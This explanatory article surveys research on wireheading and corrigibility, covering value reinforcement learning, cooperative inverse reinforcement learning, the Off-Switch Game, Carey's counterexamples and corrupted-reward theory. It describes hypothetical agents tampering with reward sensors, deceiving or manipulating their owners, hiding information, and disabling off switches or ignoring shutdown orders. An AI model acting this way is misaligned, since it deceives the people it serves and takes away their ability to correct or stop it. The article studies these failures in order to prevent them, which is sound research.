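1. The action puts the world into some state.
2. The teacher sees the state and gives it a true reward, which is its score under the true utility function.
3. A delusion function turns the true reward into the observed reward. If nobody has tampered with the sensor, it leaves the number unchanged. If the agent has fixed its sensor at 10, it turns every number into 10.
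4. The agent sees only the observed reward, and uses it to update its beliefs about which utility function is true.

The delusion function is part of the state, so the agent's action can change it.

The agent has two sets of beliefs, B and C. B covers what will happen, including which state each action leads to and which reward the agent will then observe. C covers values, giving each candidate utility function a probability. These probabilities also determine how likely each true reward is in a given state. In slides that share the paper's title, *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt (2016) calls B the physics distribution and C the ethics distribution.

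Suppose the kitchen robot leaves the pans dirty and sets its receiver to always read 10. B gives a probability of 1 that the robot will observe a 10. If the robot is 80% sure that its owner would give dirty pans a 2, and 20% sure that the owner would give them a 10, C gives a probability of only 0.2 that the true reward is 10.

### Why treating reward as evidence is not enough

The agent can't see the true reward, so it updates on the observed reward as if it were true. It discards every candidate that would have given the state a different score, then rescales the probabilities of the others. The value of an action is then:

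- value of a = Σ B(s | a) × B(r | s) × C(u | s, r) × u(s)

The sum covers all states s, observed rewards r and candidate utility functions u. Every candidate still possible after the update gives the state a score of r, so their weighted average is also r. The sum then reduces to Σ B(s | a) × B(r | s) × r, which is the expected observed reward. Without a further rule, the agent is no better than a reward maximizer.

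The paper illustrates this with a chess-playing agent that can either reach a neutral position or lose. The possible rewards are −1, 0 and 1. Two candidate utility functions both assign 0 to the neutral position, but the first assigns −1 to a loss and the second assigns it 1. The first is correct, and the agent gives it a probability of 2/3.

If the agent loses with its sensor intact, it expects to see −1 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3, for an average of −1/3. But it can also lose and set its sensor to always read 1. Only the second utility function assigns 1 to a loss, so the agent becomes certain that this function is correct and that losing has a utility of 1. The agent therefore loses on purpose. It can't do the same in the neutral position, because neither utility function assigns 1 to that position.

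The agent errs by predicting rewards with one model and interpreting them with another. B correctly predicts that a sensor fixed at 1 will report 1 whatever happens, but the update treats the report as genuine. An agent that took the state of its sensor into account would learn nothing from the report, so its belief in the second function would stay at 1/3. Everitt and Hutter thought such an agent would probably solve the problem directly. But they feared that designers would find it too hard to specify how every possible state of the world affects the reward signal, especially if the agent represents the world in a form people can't read, as a neural network does.

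### The consistency rule

Instead, they allowed the agent to take an action only if B and C agree about the reward. For every reward r, and every state s that the action might lead to:

- B(r | s) = C(r | s)

In other words, the agent must expect to observe each reward exactly as often as it expects that reward to be the true one. Everitt and Hutter call actions that pass this test consistency-preserving. The agent can check whether an action passes by comparing its own probabilities, so designers don't have to list every way of tampering with a sensor.

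| Action | Reward the agent expects to see (B) | True reward it expects (C) | Value without the rule | Does the rule allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the neutral position, sensor intact | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Lose, sensor intact | −1 (2/3) or 1 (1/3) | −1 (2/3) or 1 (1/3) | −1/3 | Yes |
| Lose, sensor fixed at 1 | 1 | −1 (2/3) or 1 (1/3) | 1 | No |

The proof that this removes the incentive is short. For any allowed action, the agent's expected future belief in a utility function u, averaged over the rewards it might observe, is:

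- Σ B(r | s) × C(u | s, r)
- = Σ C(r | s) × C(u) × C(r | s, u) ÷ C(r | s)
- = Σ C(u) × C(r | s, u)
- = C(u)

The second line uses the rule to replace B with C, and writes out the updated belief using Bayes' rule. C(r | s) then cancels. The remaining probabilities, C(r | s, u), add up to 1 because u gives each state exactly one score. The average is therefore the agent's present belief, which is a version of the conservation of expected ethics that Armstrong had proposed. Substituting it into the agent's formula gives:

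- value of a = Σ B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s)

The observed reward no longer appears in the formula, so the agent gains nothing by falsifying it. In the chess example, the neutral position is worth 0 and losing is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent now tries not to lose.

The agent can still learn from the reward it receives, just as someone can look in the fridge to find out whether there is milk. Everitt and Hutter compare an agent that falsifies its reward to someone who opens the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of their eyes.

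Designers could instead build an agent that uses the last formula directly and updates C after each reward. But like any agent whose utility function keeps changing, it would have an incentive to stop itself from learning. The constrained agent avoids this incentive because it judges each outcome by the beliefs it will have after seeing the reward.

### The toy experiment

Everitt and Hutter tested the rule in a small simulated world with 20 states, one for each combination of five conditions of the outside world and four settings of the reward sensor. Rewards were whole numbers from −3 to 3. The sensor could report them accurately, reverse their sign, always report −3 or always report 3. The ten candidate utility functions were weighted at the start to favor simpler ones. Each agent could go directly to any state.

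The reward maximizer always chose a state where the sensor was stuck at 3. The constrained agent chose only from actions that passed the test. Under most settings, all of these actions left the sensor accurate. Everitt reports in his slides that when the agents acted repeatedly, the constrained agent usually learned the true utility function, although agents of this kind sometimes stop exploring too early.

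The constrained agent first had to work out C from B, using two states that the programmers guaranteed were free of tampering. In a trusted state, the observed reward is the true reward, so the probability B gives to each reward must equal the total probability C gives to the utility functions that assign it. For example, if the chess agent's sensor is intact and B gives a probability of 2/3 to receiving −1 for a loss, C must give the first utility function a probability of 2/3. The neutral position would not help determine C, because both functions give it the same score.

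In the experiment, each trusted state provided seven equations, one for each reward level. There were ten unknown probabilities, so one state couldn't determine them all, but two well-chosen states were enough to recover C almost exactly.

This was an easy case, because the programmers had built B from probabilities for the same ten utility functions, so a matching C had to exist. A real agent's predictions might not match any combination of the candidates its designers had considered. Everitt and Hutter left open how well the method would work if B and C agreed only approximately.

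### What the designers must get right

The proof assumes that B and C agree whenever the sensor is accurate. Designers have to ensure this, and a mistake could make the rule allow the behaviour it was meant to prevent. Suppose they calculate C for the chess agent from a lost game without noticing that the sensor is stuck at 1. They would conclude that the second utility function is certainly correct. The agent would then lose on purpose, and the test would allow this even though the sensor was still stuck.

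Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues later warned in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) that agents treating observed reward as evidence are "not fail-safe", because they may have no way to tell which rewards are false.

The rule may also be too strict, because B and C must agree in every state that an action could lead to, however unlikely. The proof assumes that at least one action passes, but an agent that never completely rules out a sensor failure might find that none do. Everitt and Hutter suggested that future work might require agreement only on average.

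The choice of candidate utility functions matters too. Suppose that, under one candidate, a high sensor reading is good in itself. An agent that believed this would want to alter its sensor even if it weren't trying to influence what it learned. No reward can be evidence against this candidate, because the utility it assigns always matches the sensor reading. Everitt and Hutter proved that the problem disappears if no candidate depends on the state of the sensor. Otherwise, designers have to hope that such candidates start with too little weight to affect the agent's choices.

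Even when all the assumptions hold, the rule doesn't make the agent cautious. Everitt's slides describe a version of Cake or Death in which the agent can bake one cake or kill one person, with both utility functions again equally likely. The unconstrained agent kills someone and sets its sensor to always read 1, which convinces it that killing was right. The constrained agent can't do this, but it expects the same value from baking a cake as from killing someone with its sensor intact, so it chooses between them arbitrarily. It may kill someone and only then learn, from a reward of 0, that people wanted cake.

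The theorem covers only one action and one reward. Everitt and Hutter said the natural next task was to extend it to many steps. They also left open whether their agent avoids the problems with value learning that Soares listed in 2015, such as resistance to correction.

### False rewards that pass the test

The test compares how often the agent expects to see each reward with how often it expects that reward to be true. It doesn't check whether any particular reward is accurate.

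Everitt and Hutter say that the chess agent could pass the test with a sensor that always reports 0, or with one that swaps −1 and 1. By their definition, this is correct only in the neutral position, where the true reward is certain to be 0 and both sensors would report 0. After a loss, the swapped sensor would report 1 with probability 2/3, but C gives a true reward of 1 a probability of only 1/3, so the test would forbid the swap.

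But if the two utility functions were equally likely, the swap would pass the test even after a loss. The agent would see a reward of 1 when the true reward was −1, and would become certain that the wrong utility function was correct.

Armstrong's *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough* (2016) raised the corresponding problem for an AI that learns by asking people questions. If the AI considers two answers equally likely, it could build a robot that randomly rewires people to give one answer or the other. It could also build one that predicts each person's answer and rewires them to give the opposite. Neither robot would change the AI's expected future beliefs, so both would satisfy conservation of expected ethics.

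The constrained agent would have no positive reason to build either robot, and building one would take effort. Everitt and Hutter also expected the agent to prefer accurate evidence, since altering a signal can't make it more informative. But this preference may not protect people in the one-step model. The agent takes every answer at face value, so a random answer would leave it as confident as an honest one, and it would calculate that it had lost no information.

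### Does a misled teacher fit the model?

All the paper's worked examples involve altered sensors. In the model, the teacher always sees the true state and scores it correctly, and errors arise only when the delusion function changes the score. The model has no obvious way to represent a teacher who doesn't know about the dirty pans in the cupboard.

Designers could make the model fit by treating the owner's mistake as part of the delusion function. The true reward would be the score the owner would give after seeing everything, and the observed reward would be the score the owner actually enters. Suppose the kitchen robot is 80% sure that its owner would give hidden dirty pans a 2, and thinks there is a 20% chance that the owner only wants a clear worktop and would give them a 10. If the robot hides the pans, it is certain that it will receive a 10, but under C a true 10 has a probability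 of only 0.2, so the rule forbids hiding them.

This works only if the designers calculated C from cases where the owner wasn't fooled. If they used trials in which the owner never opened the cupboard, the scores would make it look as if the owner cares only about the worktop, and hiding the pans would pass the test. It is harder to guarantee that a person has noticed everything relevant than it is for engineers to inspect a sensor.

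The paper also assumes that rewards are accurate unless the agent deliberately interferes with them. That is reasonable for a working sensor, but a person can give the wrong reward without any interference, for example by overlooking a dirty pan that nobody has hidden.

In his slides, Everitt asks whether the agent would drug people to make them permanently happy. He answers that it depends on whether the action is consistency-preserving, which in turn depends on whether the agent is already fairly certain that the drugged state has high utility. The same applies to threatening people so that they give high rewards. The rule protects people from these tactics only as well as C describes what they want. The model does not cover changes to the teacher's preferences, because it gives the teacher one fixed utility function.

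### Learning from demonstrations and advice

Everitt and Hutter claimed that agents that learn from demonstrations or advice have the same weakness. In their framework, r can stand for any signal that provides evidence about values. In inverse reinforcement learning, r is the action the teacher takes, and in one form of apprenticeship learning, where the agent asks what to do, r is the action the teacher recommends. C then gives the probability that a teacher with a particular utility function would take or recommend that action.

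For example, the kitchen robot could play itself a false recording of its owner stacking dirty pans. If it treated the recording as genuine, it would conclude that the owner wanted the pans stacked, and stacking them is easier than washing them. Everitt and Hutter expected that their rule could be adapted to prevent this, but didn't prove it. Everitt also says in his slides that inverse reinforcement learning handles threats better than learning from reward does.

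The claim applies to simple designs that take the signal at face value. It is weaker against the Bayesian designs Christiano had in mind. Such a robot would take into account that it had made the recording itself, so it would learn nothing about its owner from the recording.

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) analyzed this approach for agents that act over many steps. In their example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area on a grid. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's initial reward function favours rocks. The user corrects the function if the agent visits, but the agent can also change it by stepping on certain squares. A standard reward maximizer changes the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both. An agent that treats the user's correction as trustworthy evidence of a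 fixed, true reward function visits the user as soon as possible and then collects only diamonds.

Under the paper's assumptions, the second agent's only reason to influence the user's feedback is to make it more informative. This is often desirable, but Everitt and colleagues warn that such an agent might forcefully interrogate the user. The agent also never observes the true reward, so it can't learn from experience how feedback relates to what the user wants, and designers have to specify that relationship. They could assume that people act more or less rationally to get what they want, but this doesn't hold for feedback the agent has tampered with.

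## Does treating the human as a partner remove the reason to manipulate?

Treating the human as a partner removes one reason to manipulate. A robot that maximizes what its owner really wants gains nothing from false evidence about those wants, as long as its model of the owner is correct. The robot may still gain by steering what the owner does, and if its model is wrong, it may gain from false evidence too.

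Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues proposed treating the human as a partner in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (CIRL, 2016). They saw two faults in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. First, a robot that adopted the inferred reward as its own might watch its owner make coffee every morning and learn to want coffee for itself. Second, the method assumes the person is simply doing the task efficiently. Someone who makes coffee quickly while a robot watches teaches it less well than someone who explains the steps and shows it where the spare beans are.

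### One reward, two players

CIRL is a game between a human and a robot:

1. The game starts with a state of the world and a parameter θ, both drawn from a probability distribution that the two players know.
2. The human sees θ, but the robot doesn't.
3. At each step, both players see the current state and choose an action, and each then sees what the other did.
4. Both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state, the two actions and θ. The robot can't observe how large it is.

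θ stands for everything about the human's preferences that the robot doesn't know, such as how much the owner cares about clean pans compared with quiet. It is static, meaning that it keeps the same value throughout the game, so CIRL, like Everitt and Hutter's model, leaves out changes to what the owner wants.

Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors compare this with the economics of employment, where a company designs incentives for workers who have desires of their own. The CIRL robot has no desires of its own and differs from the human only in not knowing θ. This assumes that engineers can build such a robot. A system trained to collect approval scores would not be playing this game, because its reward would be the scores.

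The definition includes no separate reward for teaching or learning. The robot learns because it needs to know more about θ to serve the human well, and the human teaches because a better-informed robot will earn more of the reward they share.

### What the robot has to remember

Games in which several players each have private information are extremely hard to solve, because each player may need to reason about everything the others might have seen. CIRL is much easier to solve because the only private information is θ.

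The proof uses an imaginary coordinator who sees everything both players see, but not θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule, such as "wash a pan if you care about clean pans, otherwise sit down". The coordinator knows the rule, so the human's action is evidence about θ. This turns the game into a problem for one decision-maker who can't see the whole situation. If the kitchen can be in 100 states and θ can take 5 values, there are 500 possible situations to keep track of.

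The robot's belief about θ is therefore a sufficient statistic, meaning that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's current belief. If two histories leave the kitchen in the same state and the robot with the same belief, the robot can act the same way after both without doing any worse.

The result describes the best two players could do if they agreed on their policies before the human saw θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call programming both players this way "clearly infeasible in reality". Finding the policies also still takes a lot of computation. According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), later researchers found a more efficient method, in which the human chooses actions partly to inform the robot and the robot interprets them with that in mind, but robots still can't do the planning while they are running.

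### Paperclips and staples

A small example shows why a good teacher may not demonstrate the best action. A human first chooses to make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. A robot then chooses to make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1.

The robot acts last, so it should do whatever is best for the average value of θ under its belief. If it believes that θ is between 0 and 1/3, for example, it should act as if θ were 1/6 and make 90 staples. It should make 50 of each only if the average is between 4/9 and 5/9.

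A human who ignored the robot would make two staples if θ were below 0.5, two paperclips if θ were above 0.5, and one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. A robot that expected this would respond to two staples by making 90 staples, to two paperclips by making 90 paperclips, and to one of each by making 50 of each.

The human can do better by taking that response into account. When θ is below 0.5, the choice is between:

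- Two staples, then 90 staples from the robot: 92 × (1 − θ)
- One of each, then 50 of each from the robot: 1 + 50 = 51

Making one of each is better when 1 − θ is less than 51/92, which means θ is above 41/92. By symmetry, when θ is above 0.5, it is better as long as θ is below 51/92. So the human should make one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55. The robot's responses are still the best ones after this change, so neither player has a reason to deviate.

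Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so the human gives up 0.02 by making one of each. That choice leads the robot to make 50 of each, worth 50, instead of 90 staples, worth 45.9.

The gain from instructive demonstrations is modest when averaged over all values of θ. If the robot learned nothing, it would make 50 of each, and the pair would earn 51.5. Ordinary demonstrations raise this to 69, and instructive ones to about 69.3. The example proves that expert demonstrations can be suboptimal, but here they already provide most of the benefit.

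### Expert and instructive demonstrations

Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors also tested the idea in a simulation. In the first half of each run, a simulated human steered a robot around a grid where some areas were worth more than others. The robot inferred a reward function from the path, then started from a random square and moved on its own.

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2016) compared two kinds of demonstration. The expert demonstrator collected as much reward as it could, so it typically went straight to the best square and stayed there. The instructive demonstrator gave up some reward to visit a mix of squares similar to what the robot would expect to see given the true reward function. In the paper's example, it visited both valuable areas, and the robot learned about both.

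The experiment tested both demonstrators on 500 randomly chosen reward functions, with either 3 or 10 features describing the grid. It measured how much reward the robot lost by not knowing the true function and, in two ways, how far the robot's estimate was from that function. Instructive demonstrations did better on all three measures (F > 962 and p < 0.0001 for each). The large F values show that the advantage was very consistent, but not how much it would matter in practice. On two of the measures, the gap was wider with 3 features, which suggests that simpler preferences are easier to teach.

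A second experiment varied how competent the robot expected the human to be. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from it, and one that expects perfection also has trouble learning, because many different reward functions lead to the same perfect path. The robot lost the least reward when it expected a fairly competent human who made some mistakes.

Both demonstrators were programs, so the experiment did not test whether people teach this way. Still, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected experienced users to start choosing demonstrations that teach quickly, and warned designers not to assume otherwise.

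### Why false evidence doesn't pay

The CIRL robot has no reward signal to seize. It also can't increase its reward by convincing itself that the human wants something easy, because the reward depends on the true θ, whatever the robot believes.

The kitchen robot from the earlier example is 80% sure its owner wants the pans washed, and its leading question would make half of the owners who want washing say "don't bother". Suppose washing is worth 6 to an owner who wants it, stacking is worth 10 to an owner who wants that instead, and the wrong job is worth nothing.

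| How the robot interprets answers | Expected value of the neutral question | Expected value of the leading question |
|---|---|---|
| It takes the wording into account | 6.8 | 4.8 |
| It takes every answer at face value | 6.8 | 8.4 |

The first robot correctly treats "don't bother" as weak evidence, so it washes the pans anyway. Its expected value is therefore 4.8, the same as for washing the pans without asking. The second robot expects to talk its owner into the more valuable job, so it prefers the leading question.

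If a CIRL robot has a correct model, its learning process is uninfluenceable in Armstrong's sense, as Christiano expected of Bayesian designs. The model must capture how the owner's answers vary with both θ and the robot's own behaviour. A robot that misreads the owner's actions can become confident of the wrong θ, and its reasons for honesty then no longer protect the owner.

### Steering what the human does

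The reward also depends on the human's actions, so the robot has a reason to influence them. If the owner is about to put a cast-iron pan in the dishwasher, the robot can warn them or hide the pan. If both work equally well and θ includes no dislike of being tricked, the robot has no reason to prefer the honest method.

Influencing the human can also help the robot learn. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022) studied a robot that unlocks doors in a maze while a human walks to a target that only the human knows. The robot controls which routes are available by choosing which doors to open, and the human's choice between them reveals more about the target than it would in one fixed maze. The robot announces its policy before the human moves, so the human knows about the influence, but an owner who didn't know might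 call the same behaviour a trap.

In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) asked whether a robot that shares the human's reward would ever hide information from the human. "Assistance game" is a later name for CIRL and its extensions. In this version, one or both players may see only part of the state. They compared actions that have the same effect on the world but give the human different amounts of information, and found three reasons for the robot to choose the less informative one.

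The robot may be using the interference as a signal. Suppose a robot that can't speak covers the kitchen clock only when it smells gas. An owner who knows this habit can't see the time but learns about the leak. Emmons and colleagues proved that such an action can be optimal even with a perfectly rational human. They also proved that there is always an optimal solution without interference if interference is judged by the robot's whole policy. By that standard, covering the clock isn't interference, because the owner learns more from the habit than it hides.

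The robot may hide information from a person to learn their preferences. If the person picks whatever looks best at the moment, the robot can hide some information and see what they pick without it. The robot no longer has this reason to hide information if the person plays optimally or has a separate way to tell the robot their preferences.

The robot may also be protecting the human from mistakes. Many models assume that people make more errors when the options are close in value. Suppose one cleaning product is always better than another, by 1 point on half of all days and by 9 points on the rest. Under a standard version of the error model, an owner who can see the exact difference loses an average of 0.135 points a day to mistakes, nearly all of it on the days when the products are close. An owner who knows only the average difference, 5 points, loses about 0.033 points a day, so the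 robot gains by hiding the labels.

Emmons and his co-authors call this "interference" rather than "deception", because a human who knows the robot's policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world. An owner who takes what they see at face value doesn't have that protection.

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives an example of a robot distorting the instructions it receives. An operator has one of three preferences, numbered 0, 1 and 2. Left alone, the operator reports the right number, but manipulation shifts the report up by one, with 2 becoming 0. The CIRL robot's best policy is to manipulate the operator and then undo the shift. Because the robot knows the shift, it loses no information, so any small side benefit makes manipulation worthwhile. But if manipulation affects the operator differently than the robot expects, the robot corrects for the wrong shift and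 acts on a preference the operator doesn't have.

### The Off-Switch Game

An off switch is a test of whether the robot will leave the human in charge. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, considered a robot with one plan, whose value to the human is U. The robot moves first and can do one of three things:

- Carry out the plan without letting the human intervene, for example by disabling the switch. This is worth U.
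- Tell the human about the plan and wait. If the human allows it, this is worth U. If the human switches the robot off, it is worth 0.
- Switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Suppose the kitchen robot plans to throw out some old newspapers. It assigns a 90% probability to the owner wanting them gone, in which case the plan is worth 10, and a 10% probability to the owner keeping them, in which case it is worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. If the robot waits, a rational owner will stop it only when the plan is bad, so waiting has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. The robot leaves its switch alone because letting the owner use it raises the expected value by 2.

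Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that when the human is rational, waiting is never worse for the robot than the alternatives, and is strictly better when the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. Waiting helps because the human's decision gives the robot information about U. A lightning strike that switches off the robot gives it no such information, so the robot has a reason to protect itself from lightning.

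People also make mistakes. If the owner gives the wrong answer with probability e, waiting is worth 0.9 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.1 × e × 20, or 9 − 11e. Once e is above 2/11, about 18%, the robot does better by acting on its own. If the robot were certain that the plan was good, it would do better by acting on its own whenever the owner had any chance of making a mistake.

The original analysis uses a human whose mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. The human allows the plan with probability 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less rational human. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the next best option is:

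- Δ = σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × P(correction)

The slope is how quickly the chance of permission rises as the plan gets better, so it measures how well the human's decisions track U. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the corrections were random. The robot therefore defers more when it is uncertain and the human is competent, and less when it is confident that it knows the right answer. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors accept less deference in some cases. They point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

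In simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Adding uncertainty beyond that made it more willing to defer but less useful, and its usefulness fell more sharply when it had more plans to choose from.

### Replies to the Off-Switch Game

Some replies changed the model of the human. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) replaced the error-prone human with a rational one whose utility function is random, which made it possible to calculate the robot's best action for any belief and any kind of irrationality. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human sends the robot a message about their preferences before it decides. The main conclusions still hold. The robot never disables its switch if the human is fully rational. If the human is less rational, the robot leaves the switch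 alone only if it is uncertain about those preferences.

Other assumptions matter more. In the original game, asking the human to decide doesn't reduce the payoff, and Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022 that the main results depend on this. In the newspaper example, if interrupting the owner took away 3 points, waiting would be worth 6 and the robot would act without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted that the switch is the robot's only source of information about U. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, read the owner's messages to find out about the newspapers, and then decide.

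The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption and found that a robot may bypass even a perfectly rational human. In their example, a robot has some code that will delete files for its user. The user knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the robot knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

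| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always asks, the user does best to refuse on version 1.0, where the code does more harm than good on average, and to agree on version 2.0. The pair then earn an average of (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1. If the robot runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, they earn an average of (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75. The best policy therefore runs the code without asking the user half the time.

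Letting either player tell the other everything they have seen solves the problem, because the better-informed player can then decide. But Garber and colleagues found that partial measures, such as giving the human more information, giving the robot less, or adding a limited communication channel, can make the robot defer less often. A shared reward doesn't prevent this, because the robot is serving the human's interests in all of these cases.

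### Carey's counterexamples

Hadfield-Menell's robot defers because it is uncertain about U. Ryan Carey asked in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* what happens when the robot is certain of something false.

In his example, θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot values the risky action at 2 + 52θ instead. This is either 2 or 54, always more than 1, so the faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human advises. In half of these cases, or 5% overall, the result is −50, which contributes −2.5 to the game's expected value. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the other 95% of cases add at most 1.9, and the expected value is negative whatever the human does.

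Carey then let the human order a shutdown, worth 0, after the robot starts on the risky path. The faulty robot disobeys because it expects continuing to be worth 2 or 54. It is uncertain about θ, as it should be under the theory, and it may learn θ correctly from the order. But under its formula, no value of θ would make shutting down look better than continuing.

He tried several repairs:

- Programmers hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown order. The human can then ask for the safe action and order a shutdown if the robot disobeys, which earns 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9.
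- The robot has the same hard-coded rule but can take a route that avoids the place where it would receive the order. The faulty robot takes that route, and the expected value is negative again.
- Programmers add a large reward for shutting down. The robot now shuts down even when it has the correct formula, so it never does anything useful and the game is worth 0.

The theorems about the Off-Switch Game still hold, but they assume that the robot updates to correct probabilities for θ. Carey argued that an off switch is most necessary when this assumption fails. A wrong starting probability could cause the same problem as a sign error, and a real system would need many approximations, any of which might contain a mistake.

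### When should a robot obey?

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), by Smitha Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, defends a robot that decides for itself whether to follow an order. With a perfect model of the human, such a robot can always do better than one that obeys blindly, because people sometimes give orders that don't serve their own preferences. Milli and her co-authors also found that a robot obeys less than it should if its model leaves out something the human cares about, and obeys more if its model includes irrelevant features. For now, they recommend richer models and approximations that err on the side of obedience.

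They also proposed a safeguard in which the robot follows orders for a fixed period and then checks whether its model would have predicted them. If the model fails, the robot defers to the human permanently. Carey replied with the example of a robot that can't tell a good action from a bad one. It treats both as the same action, and whenever it tries to perform that action, it does the bad one. During the test it sees the human repeatedly order this action, predicts every order correctly, and passes. It does the bad action from then on, so if the good action was shutting down, the robot has learned to ignore the off switch.

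*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes the disagreement as a debate over whether conditional obedience is a feature or a bug. Milli and colleagues mainly wanted to prevent the harm a robot does by following a mistaken order, while Carey mainly wanted the human to retain control when the robot itself is mistaken. Carey proposed instead a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that could override the rest of the system. The robot would need no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it, even if its reward function and starting beliefs were wrong. He thought such a system could be described within CIRL, but he didn't supply one.

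Carey and Everitt later proved that a CIRL robot will shut down when an informed human would want it to, if four conditions hold. The robot must be able to work out the human's values from what it observes, know everything the human has observed, and have full control over whether it shuts down. The human must also never request an unnecessary shutdown. The result covers only shutdown, so the robot may still have manipulated the human beforehand.

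## What can an agent learn when its feedback may be false?

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent can't use its feedback to learn what people want if there is no limit on how that feedback could be false. They also proved that it may be able to if only some of the feedback is false and it can check one report against another. Work on value reinforcement learning had dealt mainly with agents that falsify their own rewards, but the 2017 model covers false rewards from any cause.

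### True reward and observed reward

In the model, an agent moves between a finite number of states. Each state has a true reward between 0 and 1 and a corruption function that turns the true reward into the one the agent observes. The delusion function played a similar role in value reinforcement learning.

Suppose a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. The corruption function turns every true reward into 1 in the shower, but leaves it unchanged in rooms where the sensor works. The same model can describe a badly written scoring program, a deceived supervisor or a hijacked reward channel.

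Everitt and colleagues measure performance by regret, how much less true reward the agent gets than it could have if it had known the environment from the start. If the best state gives a true reward of 0.9 per step and the agent settles in one that gives 0.2, its regret is 0.7 per step, whatever rewards it observes. Its worst-case regret is its highest regret across all the environments it might be in.

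Random errors are much easier to handle. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) analyses a training method in which an error reverses the test scores for a whole group of answers with probability p. The average training signal is then 1 − 2p times its normal size, so an error rate of 30% shrinks the signal to 40% but leaves its direction unchanged. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), researchers randomly swapped some of the labels showing which of two answers people preferred, then trained models to predict those preferences. They had to swap about 16% of the labels for one model, and 33% for another, to halve the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers.

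These results don't apply to the shower, because its error always goes in the same direction. More visits only give the robot more false rewards.

### Why more experience doesn't help

Suppose the robot observes a reward of 0.8 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower. Two different worlds could produce these observations:

| | Observed reward | True reward in world A | True reward in world B |
|---|---|---|---|
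| Kitchen | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Shower | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In world A, the sensor is accurate in the kitchen and wrong in the shower. In world B, it is the other way round. The robot sees the same numbers in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. If it always stays in the kitchen, its regret is 0 in world A and 0.8 in world B, and always staying in the shower reverses these figures. Dividing its time equally gives a regret of 0.4 in each world, and no policy has a lower worst-case regret.

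The general proof builds a twin for every environment in the same way. For each state s, with true reward R(s) and corruption function C, the twin has:

- True reward: 1 − R(s)
- Corruption function: C⁻(x) = C(1 − x)

The observed reward in the twin is C(1 − (1 − R(s))), which equals C(R(s)), the observed reward in the original. The agent therefore can't tell the two environments apart, however long it explores. Its true rewards in the two add up to 1 at every step, so it can raise its reward in one only by lowering it in the other.

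If every combination of true rewards and corruption functions is possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. Everitt and colleagues call this a no-free-lunch theorem. To do better, designers have to rule out some kinds of corruption in advance.

### Two corrupt states are enough

The researchers next assumed that corruption was limited. Some states are safe, such as a laboratory where engineers have checked the sensor, and at most q of the remaining, risky states are corrupt. The researchers also assumed an easy environment, in which the agent can reach every state and stay in any of them, and high rewards are common. For example, at least half of the risky states have a true reward of at least 0.5.

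Even so, an ordinary reward maximizer can have a long-run regret of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of risky states. An agent that tries to maximize true reward and treats observed reward only as evidence of it can have the same regret.

Suppose there are ten risky states, with observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. After visiting them all, the second agent settles in the one it thinks is best, which might be the state with an observed reward of 1. But in one possible world, that state's true reward is 0.1, and the state with an observed reward of 0.1 is really worth 1. Only two states are corrupt in that world, yet the agent gets 0.1 per step instead of 1, a regret of 0.9. If its starting beliefs had led it to prefer a different state, that choice would be just as bad in another possible world.

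This agent isn't trying to inflate its reward, but it can't tell which states are corrupt. The theorem describes the worst case, so the same agent might do well in an ordinary house. The theorem also applies only if the agent's starting beliefs would lead it to rate one state above all the others once it has seen them all, as nearly all starting beliefs would.

The laboratory doesn't help either agent, because there they learn only what it is worth to be in the laboratory.

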